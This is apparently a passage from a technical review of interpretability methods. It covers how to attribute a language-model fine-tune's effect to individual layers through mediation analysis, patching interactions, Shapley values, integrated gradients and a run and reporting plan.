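Researchers often do not know which mediator comes first. In *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes*, the mediators are depression and body mass index, and each could plausibly affect the other. The study therefore uses interventional effects, which Vansteelandt and Daniel extended to several mediators in 2017. The method estimates how the risk of gestational diabetes would change if women exposed to adversity had the same distribution of body mass index as unexposed women, rather than what one woman's body mass index would have been without adversity.

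Benkeser (2020), in *Nonparametric inference for interventional effects with multiple mediators*, gives the full definitions. For mediators M1 and M2, and within groups of people who share the same background characteristics, they are

- direct effect: the effect of treatment when we draw M1 and M2 together from untreated people;
- effect through M1: the change in the treated outcome when we draw M1 from treated instead of untreated people, with M2 drawn separately from untreated people;
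- effect through M2: the change in the treated outcome when we draw M2 from treated instead of untreated people, with M1 drawn separately from treated people;
- remainder: the total effect minus the other three.

The remainder exists because drawing the mediators separately breaks any dependence between them. The four parts always add up and require no cross-world assumption. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) adds that the parts remain well defined when the mediators share hidden causes.

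In the two-layer example, the whole fine-tune is the treatment and the two writes are the mediators. On a fixed prompt, each model has only one value to draw for each write. The direct effect is 0, the effect through layer 1's write is 1, the effect through layer 2's write is 2, and the remainder is 0. These add up to the correct total of 3, but the 2 is layer 2's whole change in write, including the part inherited from layer 1. That part is included by definition. As *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) explains, the effect through a mediator combines every path that leads from the treatment to that mediator and then directly to the outcome.

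Interventional effects therefore solve a problem that layer attribution does not have, since the order of the layers is known and hybrid runs need no cross-world assumption. Drawing writes from a distribution over many prompts would also combine a write about one topic with a write about another, creating a state that neither model produces.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses interventional effects inside a network during training to encourage additivity. The network passes its output through components that stand for concepts such as "climb" or "left turn", and training penalizes the squared difference between the components' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. This method cannot explain an existing fine-tune, because it would change the model we want to explain.

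### Why the two directions of patching disagree

Inserting a treated activation into an untreated run (denoising) measures a pure indirect effect, and restoring an untreated activation in a treated run (noising) measures a total indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that in a transformer the two results differ by the mediated interaction, which measures how much a component's effect depends on its bypass. The bypass is everything that reaches later layers without passing through that component.

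To find out when the interaction is large, Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the outcome as a function Ψ of the residual stream that the component writes to. Let δ_M be the change in the component's write and δ_B the change in its bypass. The interaction is the effect of adding δ_M when δ_B is present, minus the effect of adding it when δ_B is absent. Writing each effect as an integral of the slope of Ψ, and their difference as an integral of the change in that slope, gives

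interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ)

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. For example, suppose the stream is a single number and Ψ(z) = z², so the second derivative is 2 everywhere. With δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2, the formula gives an interaction of 4. The outputs of the four runs give the same interaction. Starting from z = 0, they are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4.

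The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if Ψ responds to the two changes separately, as a linear function does. The second condition holds in most transformers that researchers compile from short programs to test interpretability methods. In 99 of 129 such programs, no interaction exceeded 0.00001. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks without handling interactions.

In trained models, the rankings of heads by pure and by total effect agree less when the altered prompt differs more from the original, both across tasks and within the name-completion task. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural, 0.603 on a gender-bias task, and 0.513 on a task that asks for a later year. The correlation was only 0.10 on the later-year task in GPT-2 XL and 0.15 on the name-completion task in GPT-2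 medium, so in these two cases the choice between pure and total effect almost completely changes which heads look important.

### Heads that either ranking misses

The name-completion task is useful for interpreting interactions because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of 26 heads by removing groups of them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with altered prompts that contained no repeated name. Effects are in logits, and L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero:

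| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Total effect | Pure rank | Total rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Writes the right name | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Writes the right name | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | Steers later heads away from it | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Favors the wrong name | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 | 144 | 144 |

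L9H9 has a large effect when its output is the only part of the run that carries the right name, but removing it from a normal run has little effect, much as in the self-repair experiments. L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. Its signal that a name has been repeated is almost useless by itself, but the normal run depends on it.

Neither ranking recovers the known circuit. Ranking by total effect drops four backup heads, which behave like the heads that write the name, from places 4–12 to places 15–128. Ranking by pure effect puts eight of the nine heads that detect repetition or pass on its position outside the top 26. Keeping only the top 26 heads would therefore remove useful components under either ranking.

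These are averages over prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. The interpretation also depends on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, because the interactions alone would not have been enough to identify what each head does.

Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The margin fell less with all heads replaced on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Replacing only the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.52. The outside heads favor the correct name when the circuit is intact, but they favor the wrong one when the circuit heads' outputs are replaced.

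Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the interaction of two components as the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. A negative value means that each component matters less once the other is gone, as when one supplies the other's input. The value was negative for all 36 pairs of a steering head with an earlier head that detects or locates repetition. A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone, which suggests redundancy. On the year task in GPT-2 small, the loss was 0.374 logits from removing the MLP block of layer 1, 0.517 from removing that of layer 2, and 1.107 from removing both. Testing one block at a time would not reveal this interaction of 0.216.

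The signs reverse when the starting point changes, as in the wage-gap decomposition. Here, that happens if we insert components instead of removing them, so a sign means little unless researchers state where they started.

A head's interaction with the rest of the model also does not identify which heads it interacts with. Three of the backup heads had negative interactions, but removing the heads that write the name changed these three heads' effects by at most 0.02 logits. Only tests of specific pairs or groups of heads could rule out the explanation that the backup heads duplicate the heads that write the name.

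### From two prompts to two models

Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared two prompts in one model. We can instead keep the text fixed and replace the treated prompt with the fine-tuned model and the untreated prompt with the base model. Denoising then means copying a layer's write from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and noising means copying the base model's write into the fine-tuned model. The three-way decomposition still holds because it only adds and subtracts four outputs.

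The curvature bound does not carry over to this comparison. Its proof uses one function Ψ for all four runs, but fine-tuning also changes the weights of later layers, so the two models have different functions Ψ_B and Ψ_F. The interaction becomes

[Ψ_F(z_F) − Ψ_F(z_F − δ_M)] − [Ψ_B(z_B + δ_M) − Ψ_B(z_B)]

The bound fails for layer 1 of the two-layer example. Layer 1 receives the same input in both models, so δ_B is zero and the bound would require an interaction of zero. But layer 2 multiplies the stream by 1.5 with its old weight and by 2 with its new one, so changing layer 1's write by 1 has an effect of 1.5 in one model and 2 in the other. The interaction is therefore 0.5, even though there is no curvature.

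A version of the bound does hold for weight swaps. Let s_i and s_j, each between 0 and 1, scale the weight changes of layers i and j. Applying the same double integration to these scales gives

I(i,j) = Δw_iᵀ H̄_ij Δw_j

H̄_ij now contains the second derivatives of the margin with respect to one weight from each layer, averaged over all values of the two scales. In the example, the second derivative of (1 + u)(1 + v) with respect to u and v is 1, and the weight changes are 1 and 0.5, so the interaction is 0.5. Halving both weight changes would halve the single gains to 0.75 and 0.5 but cut the interaction to a quarter of its size, 0.125. This supports the expectation that light fine-tunes are closer to additive.

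The interaction between early and late layers depends on more than the size of the weight changes, however. In Zhou's experiment with invented codes, the changes were nearly the same size in both arms, yet the interaction differed by several logits. The second derivatives and the directions of the changes must therefore have differed.

Nobody has tested how well these results, which come from prompts, apply to fine-tunes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not compare base and fine-tuned models, so their rank correlations do not measure how often put-in and take-out rankings of layers would disagree. Zhou's measurements show that the interaction across one boundary can be large, but not how it divides among pairs of layers. We also don't know whether interactions between weight changes fall into recognizable groups, as interactions between GPT-2's heads do.

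### Copying an instruction at two layers

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found interactions between layers in models at several stages of training. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each as a base model, after fine-tuning on example responses, and after further training on preferences. A typical prompt contained an instruction, such as stating whether an animal can fly, followed by an animal's name.

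In one experiment, researchers stored the residual stream at the last token of the instruction. They then ran the model on the animal's name with a filler token in place of the instruction, and copied the stored stream into the filler token at one or two layers. Across all models and eight tasks, copying at two layers improved the right answer's rank by more than the sum of the two single copies, and the difference was significant in t-tests. In the 1-billion-parameter models, copying at layers 3 and 7 together worked well on the flying task, and much better than copying at either layer alone.

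One of the two outcome measures, the reciprocal rank, could produce this pattern without any interaction between layers. It is 1 if the right answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Suppose each copy alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, while both together move it to rank 1. Each copy alone raises the reciprocal rank by 0.09, but both together raise it by 0.99, even if the two copies raise the answer's logit equally and those increases add up exactly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also observed the pattern in the answer's logit, which is better evidence of an interaction.

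The design suggests why the two copies interact. Both replace the whole stream at the same token, so the copy at layer 7 overwrites whatever the copy at layer 3 left there. The layer 3 copy can have an effect only through what later tokens read from that position between layers 3 and 7. The result suggests that later tokens need to read the instruction at more than one depth.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the stored streams, and it identified the task more than 98% of the time. Information can be easy to read from a layer with a linear method even when effects do not add up across layers. The base models showed the same superadditivity, so fine-tuning did not create it. The experiment does not measure interactions between weight changes, but it gives reason to expect that testing one layer at a time will underestimate some layers' contributions.

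### Sharing the interaction equally

The Shapley value turns all these interactions into one number per layer. Imagine updating the base model's layers one by one in some order and recording how much each step adds. A layer's Shapley value is its average step over all L! orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L!] · [Y(S and i) − Y(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of layers that does not contain i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before i. In the two-layer example, layer 1 adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 1.75. Layer 2 adds 1 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, for an average of 1.25. The two averages add up to 3 because the layers' contributions add up to 3 in each order.

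The Shapley value also has a simple form in terms of the expansion over groups:

φ_i = Σ_(S containing i) I(S) / |S|

Each interaction is split equally among the layers involved in it. In the three-layer example, layer 1 receives its own 2.25, half of each of its two pair interactions, and a third of the three-way term, which add up to about 3.08 of the 7.5.

Daniel and colleagues average over 24 decompositions, applying the same rule to four paths instead of L layers. They know of no intuitive experiment that would produce the averaged effects when there are two or more mediators. The same is true of a layer's Shapley value, because no swap an engineer could make would produce 1.75.

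*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides each step further. For the input features of a model, it separates the direct effect of setting a feature from the indirect effect of the changes this causes in other features, then averages each part over all orders. If we apply this to weight changes, the direct part is the effect with later writes held fixed, and the indirect part is the effect of their response:

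| | Direct share | Indirect share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Layer 2 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Layer 1's indirect effect is 0.5 through the old layer 2 and 1 through the new one, so its indirect share is their average, 0.75. Unlike the Shapley values alone, these shares show that layer 1 ranks first only because of how layer 2 responds to it.

### Estimating Shapley values for a deep model

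An exact calculation needs the output of every hybrid. *TACTICL* (2026) runs every combination of kept and removed layers in a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. The values varied so much between datasets that no single order for removing layers worked everywhere. For a larger model, an experimenter can group the layers into blocks. Eight blocks of four layers need only 256 hybrids, but the result does not give the contribution of any single layer.

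Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated values for separate attention and MLP blocks in models such as Llama 3 8B, which has 64 of them. They removed at most four blocks at a time, because a model missing many blocks only guesses at random, and only adjacent blocks, because they expected neighbors to interact most. This reduces the number of combinations from 2^64 to about 250.

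Both shortcuts introduce bias. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first makes the values too high, since it leaves out combinations in which a block adds almost nothing, but they maintain that the ranking stays accurate. That is not guaranteed. If blocks 5 and 50 were redundant, each would seem unimportant, because no run of four adjacent blocks contains both.

They found that three blocks near the input accounted for 29 to 38% of the summed values, depending on the model. Removing just one of these blocks could reduce accuracy to chance. Like Li and colleagues' importance score, these values show what a model needs in order to work, not what fine-tuning changed.

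Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, apply Shapley values to a problem closer to fine-tuning. They compress a model's weights to about one bit each and must decide which layers get more of the limited storage. Errors from one compressed layer pass to the next, so the damage from compressing a layer depends on the state of the others. They therefore estimate each layer's share of the damage by sampling instead of testing each layer alone.

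Sampling random orders is reasonable for a fine-tune. Each order of 32 layers requires 31 hybrids, so 100 orders require about 3,100. The estimates add up to the total effect no matter how few orders we sample. Most of these hybrids should also work better than a model with missing layers, so there is less reason to restrict the sample to small or adjacent groups.

Components with low individual Shapley values can still matter as a group. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated values for the 256 expert blocks of Mixtral 8x7B on arithmetic, then removed blocks while the model solved GSM8K problems. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly raised accuracy from about 65%. Removing the lowest five reduced accuracy by 4%, and removing the lowest 70 reduced it by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert.

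### Following the weights from base to fine-tuned

Integrated gradients produce shares that add up without any hybrids. The method originally explained predictions by moving gradually from a baseline input to the actual one. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026), a paper on image restoration, derives a version for weights. Let θ(t) = θ_B + t(θ_F − θ_B), so that t = 0 is the base model and t = 1 the fine-tuned one. The share of weight p is

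share of p = Δw_p · ∫ ∂Y(θ(t))/∂w_p dt, with t from 0 to 1

A layer's share is the sum of the shares of its weights. The layers' shares add up to the total effect because the integral accumulates the change in output along the whole path.

In the two-layer example, u = 1 + t and v = 0.5 + 0.5t. The slope with respect to u is 1 + v = 1.5 + 0.5t, which averages 1.75 along the path. Multiplying by the change of 1 in u gives a contribution of 1.75. The slope with respect to v is 1 + u = 2 + t, which averages 2.5, and multiplying by the change of 0.5 in v gives 1.25. Using only the gradient at the base model, as Weight Patching's first-order score does, gives contributions of 1.5 and 1, which leave out the interaction. Using only the gradient at the fine-tuned model gives 2 and 1.5, which include the interaction twice.

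These integrated shares equal the Shapley values because the output is linear in each weight when the other is fixed. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which uses integrated gradients to decide where a fine-tune needs more trainable parameters, notes that the two methods agree only under certain conditions. Suppose an interaction of 3 grows with the square of layer 1's scale but in proportion to layer 2's. Integrated gradients then give layer 1 a share of 2 and layer 2 a share of 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5. Neither division is wrong, but they use different rules to split an interaction between layers.

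In practice, an experimenter computes the gradient at perhaps 20 points along the path and averages the results. This takes 20 forward and backward passes per prompt and gives shares for every layer, head and neuron at once. The difference between the sum of the shares and the measured total effect is the overall error from using a finite number of points, although errors in different layers could cancel.

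In every model along the path, all layers have moved the same fraction of the way, so the path avoids the mismatched hybrids that can distort a sweep. The half-strength medical models in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* suggest that such intermediate models can work well. But the shares also depend on the path, and training rarely follows a straight line like this one.

### Reporting interactions or dividing them

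Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue, following Ikram and VanderWeele, that researchers should treat interactions as findings. A simple comparison supports them. Suppose that updating two layers together raises the margin by 3 in each of these cases:

| How the layers work | Gain from A alone | Gain from B alone | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
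| Either is enough | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values are identical, but reverting layer A would lower the margin by 1.5 in the first case, by nothing in the second, and by 3 in the third. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not predict the effect of reverting the layer, which is the most obvious repair. Integrated gradients would not reliably help, because they also reduce each layer's role to one number.

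There are also good reasons to divide interactions. A report of 2^32 terms would be too long to read, and some decisions require shares of a fixed total. For example, the compression method in *All for 1-Bit* distributes a limited number of bits, so a list of interactions would not be enough.

Whether two layers interact also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. In the two-layer example, updating layer 1 multiplies the base output by 1.5 and updating layer 2 multiplies it by 4/3. Updating both multiplies it by 2, which equals 1.5 × 4/3, so the interaction disappears if we measure the logarithm of the output. Likewise, if two layers' effects on the margin add up, their effects on the odds of the favored token multiply. The margin is a sensible scale for transformers because writes add up in the residual stream, but a claim that two layers "work together" is stronger if it holds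 on other scales as well.

The case for reporting interactions is stronger when explaining a fine-tune, because the explanation has to distinguish redundant layers from layers that depend on each other. The difference between a layer's put-in gain and its take-out loss already gives its interaction with the rest of the fine-tune. If this difference is small for every layer, the rules for sharing the effect among layers will usually agree, as Daniel and colleagues' 24 decompositions did, unless large interactions of opposite sign cancel. If the difference is large, a single share per layer can still help with budgeting, but it should not be the only number an engineer sees before reverting a layer.

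## Checking and reporting the result

If every layer's put-in gain agrees with its take-out loss in a 32-layer model, 66 runs per prompt are usually enough. If the two scores disagree for any layer, the experimenter needs more runs to find out which layers interact.

### A run plan for 32 layers

| Step | New runs per prompt | Running total | Reason to stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run both models unmodified | 2 | 2 | The margins barely differ |
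| Swap each fine-tuned layer into the base model | 32 | 34 | None |
| Revert each layer of the fine-tuned model | 32 | 66 | The two scores agree for every layer, and the gains add up to the total effect |
| Sweep the boundary in both orders | 58 | 124 | Both orders give each layer nearly the same step |
| Swap pairs from a short list of six layers, in and out | 30 | 154 | None |
| Swap all six layers together, in and out | 2 | 156 | Single gains and pair interactions explain the joint effect |

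Each sweep passes through 31 hybrids, but two are already among the single-layer swaps, leaving 29 new ones. Any changed weights outside the 32 layers need their own swaps.

The runs take a modest amount of compute. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 66 runs on 500 prompts of 200 tokens take about 10^17 operations for an 8-billion-parameter model. A GPU that sustains 2 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in about nine minutes. Storing the streams of the two unmodified runs nearly halves the compute, because a hybrid that changes only layer 20 can start from the stored input to layer 20. Generating text takes much more compute, so it makes sense to generate only from the unmodified models and the few hybrids that matter.

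### When to stop

A total effect near zero leaves nothing to divide among the layers, and it may simply mean that training barely changed the weights. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how strongly a hint such as "I think the answer is B" sways a model before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The stage made no measurable difference in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it changed that model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version. They conclude that this null result is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning at that scale.

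The experimenter needs to choose a tolerance before the 66 runs. A reasonable rule is to stop if no layer's two scores differ by more than 5% of the total effect and the put-in gains add up to within 10% of the total effect. The two-layer example would fail, because each layer's scores differ by 0.5, which is 17% of the total effect of 3.

This test can miss interactions that cancel. Suppose layers 1 and 2 have an interaction of +1, as do layers 3 and 4, while layers 1 and 3 have an interaction of −1, as do layers 2 and 4. Each layer's interactions then sum to zero, so its two scores agree. A first-to-last sweep would reveal the interactions, because layer 2's step would be 1 larger than its put-in gain and layer 3's would be 1 smaller. One sweep takes 29 runs, which is worthwhile when an expensive decision depends on the result.

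If the scores disagree, the short list should contain the layers with the largest disagreements and any others with large scores. Six layers form 15 pairs, and each pair needs one new run in the base model and one in the fine-tuned model. Testing all 496 pairs makes sense only if no small group of layers stands out. If the pairs do not explain the joint effect of the six layers, reporting the six as one block is better than using a rule to divide the remainder among them.

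### Checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure there makes the later ones meaningless.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Copy a model's own state or weights back into it | The margin changes |
| Swap a random set of equal size, or a random weight change of equal norm | The random swap does about as well |
| Test unrelated abilities | The hybrid is worse at everything |
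| Generate text | The margin moves but the answers do not |
| Repeat with new prompts and training seeds | Different layers come out on top |

Zhou's hybrids passed the own-state check exactly, but code that never affects the model would pass it too. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether changing later tokens alters a model's states at earlier tokens. In three Falcon-H1 checkpoints, the audit measured a difference of exactly zero at every layer. It also missed every fault the experimenters had deliberately inserted, so the zeros were worthless as evidence. Hybrid runs therefore need a positive control. The simplest is to swap in all 32 layers and any other changed weights, which should reproduce the fine-tuned model's margin.

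*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) reports a clear failure of the random check. In one test with 22 problems, activations from a clean run had a recovery rate of 45.5%, compared with 36.4 to 50.0% for random activations, depending on the seed, and 40.9% for zeros. Activations from a different layer scored 31.8 points below the clean ones, so the choice of replacement did matter. But the clean activations did not clearly beat random ones or zeros, so their recovery rate is little evidence that their specific content was responsible. They could still have a moderate advantage that a test with only 22 problems would not reliably detect.

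A random set of layers can also succeed because it happens to include an important one. Gupta and colleagues exchanged the attention patterns of six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This moved each checkpoint's response to suggested answers 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. They had decided in advance that the six layers must do more than twice as well as the strongest random set. The six layers failed this test in Tulu-3-8B because some random sets included layer 17, which contains an important attention head, and those sets moved the response 63 to 74% of the way. They then drew 20 new random sets for each of their two models, leaving out layer 17 and other layers with known roles, and every set stayed below 30%. Excluding those layers was reasonable, but it narrows the claim to the six layers mattering more than layers with no known role.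 Swapping attention patterns in other layers can also work.

A random weight change used as a control has to match more than the update's norm. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 update with equal strength in all its directions can stretch an input about eight times as far as dense random noise of the same norm. Such noise would probably do little even if the layer were unimportant. A fairer control randomizes only the update's directions, keeping its rank and strengths. In the medical audit, the random sets of matrices showed how much the choice of what to match can matter.

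The test of unrelated abilities has to be sensitive enough to detect damage. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) deleted one layer from Qwen3-8B and retested it. The model kept 95.7% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, but only 74.9% on LAMBADA, which requires the exact last word of a passage. An experimenter who used only HellaSwag would have missed most of the damage.

The safety margin can change a lot without much change in the written answers. In the 17-head study, a large drop in the margin produced few unsafe answers. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore also counts how often a patch changes the top-ranked answer. If only the probabilities change, the patch has affected the model but has not transferred the computation. In Gupta and colleagues' data, tuning raised OLMo-2's rate of giving in to hints from 0.33 to 0.43. The increase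 was significant when they read answers from the logits (p = 0.04) but not when they scored generated text (p = 0.21). The two p-values do not prove that the measures differ, but the increase remains unconfirmed.

Two scores of the same written answers can also disagree. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, patching layer 22 restored 65% of the lost urgent-care recommendations. But a language model judge rated the patched model's safety at 3.73 out of 5, above the original model's 3.57, which on its own would have suggested a complete repair.

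Because of a selection effect, a layer short-listed for its high score will usually score lower on new prompts. The experimenter should therefore choose the short list using half of the prompts and measure the listed layers on the other half. Garcia recommends adding a second batch of prompts as large as the first and checking whether the ranking changes.

Testing more seeds requires retraining, which usually takes far more compute than the hybrid runs. In the medical study above, the patched models from three training runs recommended urgent care in 22.6 to 23.7% of cases. Zhou's results varied about threefold between seeds, so the narrow range in the medical study doesn't justify skipping this check.

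### When a trained direction does more than the whole state

Some studies copy only one direction of a state and train that direction to have the desired effect. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS). Copying a DAS direction often changes the output more than copying the entire state does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this excess comes largely from the training objective, although researchers have taken it as a sign that the directions isolate a concept especially well.

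Let Δ be the difference between the two states at a location, and let w be the gradient of the outcome with respect to the state there. For small changes,

effect of copying the whole state = w · Δ

effect of copying only direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Here d has length 1. If we split the state into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others have a negative combined effect.

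In Tanyel and Ayvaz's example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so copying the whole state gives 1. Copying only the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.924, 0.383), gives 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.207, which brings the sum back to 1. The extra 0.207 depends on the halfway direction moving the second coordinate by 0.354. That coordinate is the same in both original states, so copying the whole state would not move it.

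The largest effect that any direction can have in such a case is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

If θ is the angle between w and Δ, copying the halfway direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of copying the whole state. The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees and about 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output in tasks with two possible answers. At 90 degrees, copying the halfway direction still has an effect even though copying the whole state has none.

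DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so training favors directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, where copying the whole state always gives exactly the total effect, the trained direction exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that it aimed at the total effect instead of rewarding a larger one, the trained direction's effect was typically within 3% of the total effect. This is strong evidence that the loss caused the excess, because the tasks, models and starting directions stayed the same.

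In six smaller models, the trained direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though copying the whole state, alone or together with another part of the layer, had no significant positive effect. These effects were mostly small, but a layer map made from them would include places that do not normally carry the behavior.

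Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any reported effect of a learned direction:

1. At the same location, measure the effect of copying the whole state, alone or as an addition to one other region of the same layer. Choose the larger on training examples and measure it on test examples, with an interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
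3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the model uses this location.

They also recommend repeating the learned copy with all later attention patterns frozen to measure how much of its effect depends on changes in attention. The whole procedure takes at most five patched forward passes per test pair, and their software library computes the results.

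The reference is the effect of copying the whole state at the same location, which can exceed 100% of the total effect. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at two words produced about 120% of the total effect, and Laubrock's partial copy similarly had a larger effect than the whole fine-tune. A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction, and a ratio near 1 does not prove that the direction represents the right concept.

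Tanyel and Ayvaz compared two prompts in one base model, not a base model with its fine-tuned version. The small-change formulas still apply to copying between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the receiving model's later layers are the same whether it gets one direction or the whole state, but the size of the excess in fine-tunes is unknown. The 16 directions in the month-arithmetic experiment raise less concern, because the experimenters chose them by the size of the change in the state, not by their effect on the answers.

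### Two ways to swap layers

How the swap is done can also change a layer map. Garcia studied which layers a developer can delete from a single model, using two tests of whether layers i and j are similar. Replacement overwrites layer i with a copy of layer j, so j's weights run twice and i's don't run. Interchange swaps the positions of the two layers, so both still run. Garcia scored each test by how much it changed the next-token probabilities.

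In Qwen3-8B, the most similar pair was layers 15 and 17 by replacement and layers 25 and 26 by interchange. Garcia then used each ranking to choose three layers to delete and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text:

| Model | Layers chosen by replacement | Rise | Layers chosen by interchange | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
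| Llama-3.1-8B | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |

The Qwen comparison favors interchange somewhat, because Garcia restricted the interchange selection to a region of similar layers. A more spread-out interchange selection raised perplexity by 15.3%, still much less than replacement did. In Llama, the two rankings gave entirely different layers with almost the same loss in performance, so equal performance does not mean two maps agree.

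Neither test is better for every purpose. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-8B, replacement scores predicted the damage from deleting a single layer better than interchange scores did (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62), but they were worse for choosing groups of three layers.

Garcia never swapped layers between a base model and a fine-tuned one, so these results apply to fine-tuning only by analogy. Put-in and take-out swaps also measure different things, and both are reasonable. If one paper finds that a fine-tune works through layer 12 and another finds layer 20, the models may differ, or the papers may have used different swaps. A reader can tell which explanation is right only if both papers used the same intervention, reference model, unit, token positions and outcome. If they didn't, running both methods on one of the models shows how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

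The numbering also needs checking. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* defines its hybrids by the number of initial layers taken from one model, but the numbering in its figures starts at zero, so each plotted value is one lower than the number of layers taken.

### A short reporting form

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* includes a completed "transition report" for its medical fine-tune. The report labels evidence as correlational or causal, links claims to data and code, and lists what remains unknown, such as when during training the harmful behavior appeared. That format suits an audit of a whole model update. A layer attribution also has to specify the reference state and the interaction, because readers can't interpret its scores without them.

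The following form is filled in for an invented fine-tune. The model does not exist, and all the numbers are made up.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Treatment | The LoRA weight changes that teach a 32-layer chat model to answer every question in German, switched on or off by layer |
| Mediator | For layer 9's weight change, the writes of layers 10 to 32. In the base model, 0.1 logits of its effect are direct and 1.9 pass through these writes. The other scores are full effects, with no mediator |
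| Reference state | Both. Put-in gains use the base model: 2.0 for layer 9 and 0.5 for layer 21. Take-out losses use the fine-tuned model: 4.5 and 3.2 |
| Unit | One whole layer, attention and MLP together, numbered from 1 |
| Outcome | The logit of the first German token minus that of the base model's preferred English token. The total effect is 8.0. The fine-tuned model writes 97% of its answers in German, compared with 14% after reverting layers 9 and 21 |
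| Interaction | 2.4 between layers 9 and 21, measured in the base model. All 32 put-in gains add up to 5.0, so other groups of layers account for the remaining 0.6 |
| Uncertainty | The 95% interval for the pair's interaction is 2.1 to 2.7 over 250 prompts not used to choose the pair. Three training seeds give 2.4, 1.7 and 2.9. In one seed, layer 22 takes the place of layer 21 |
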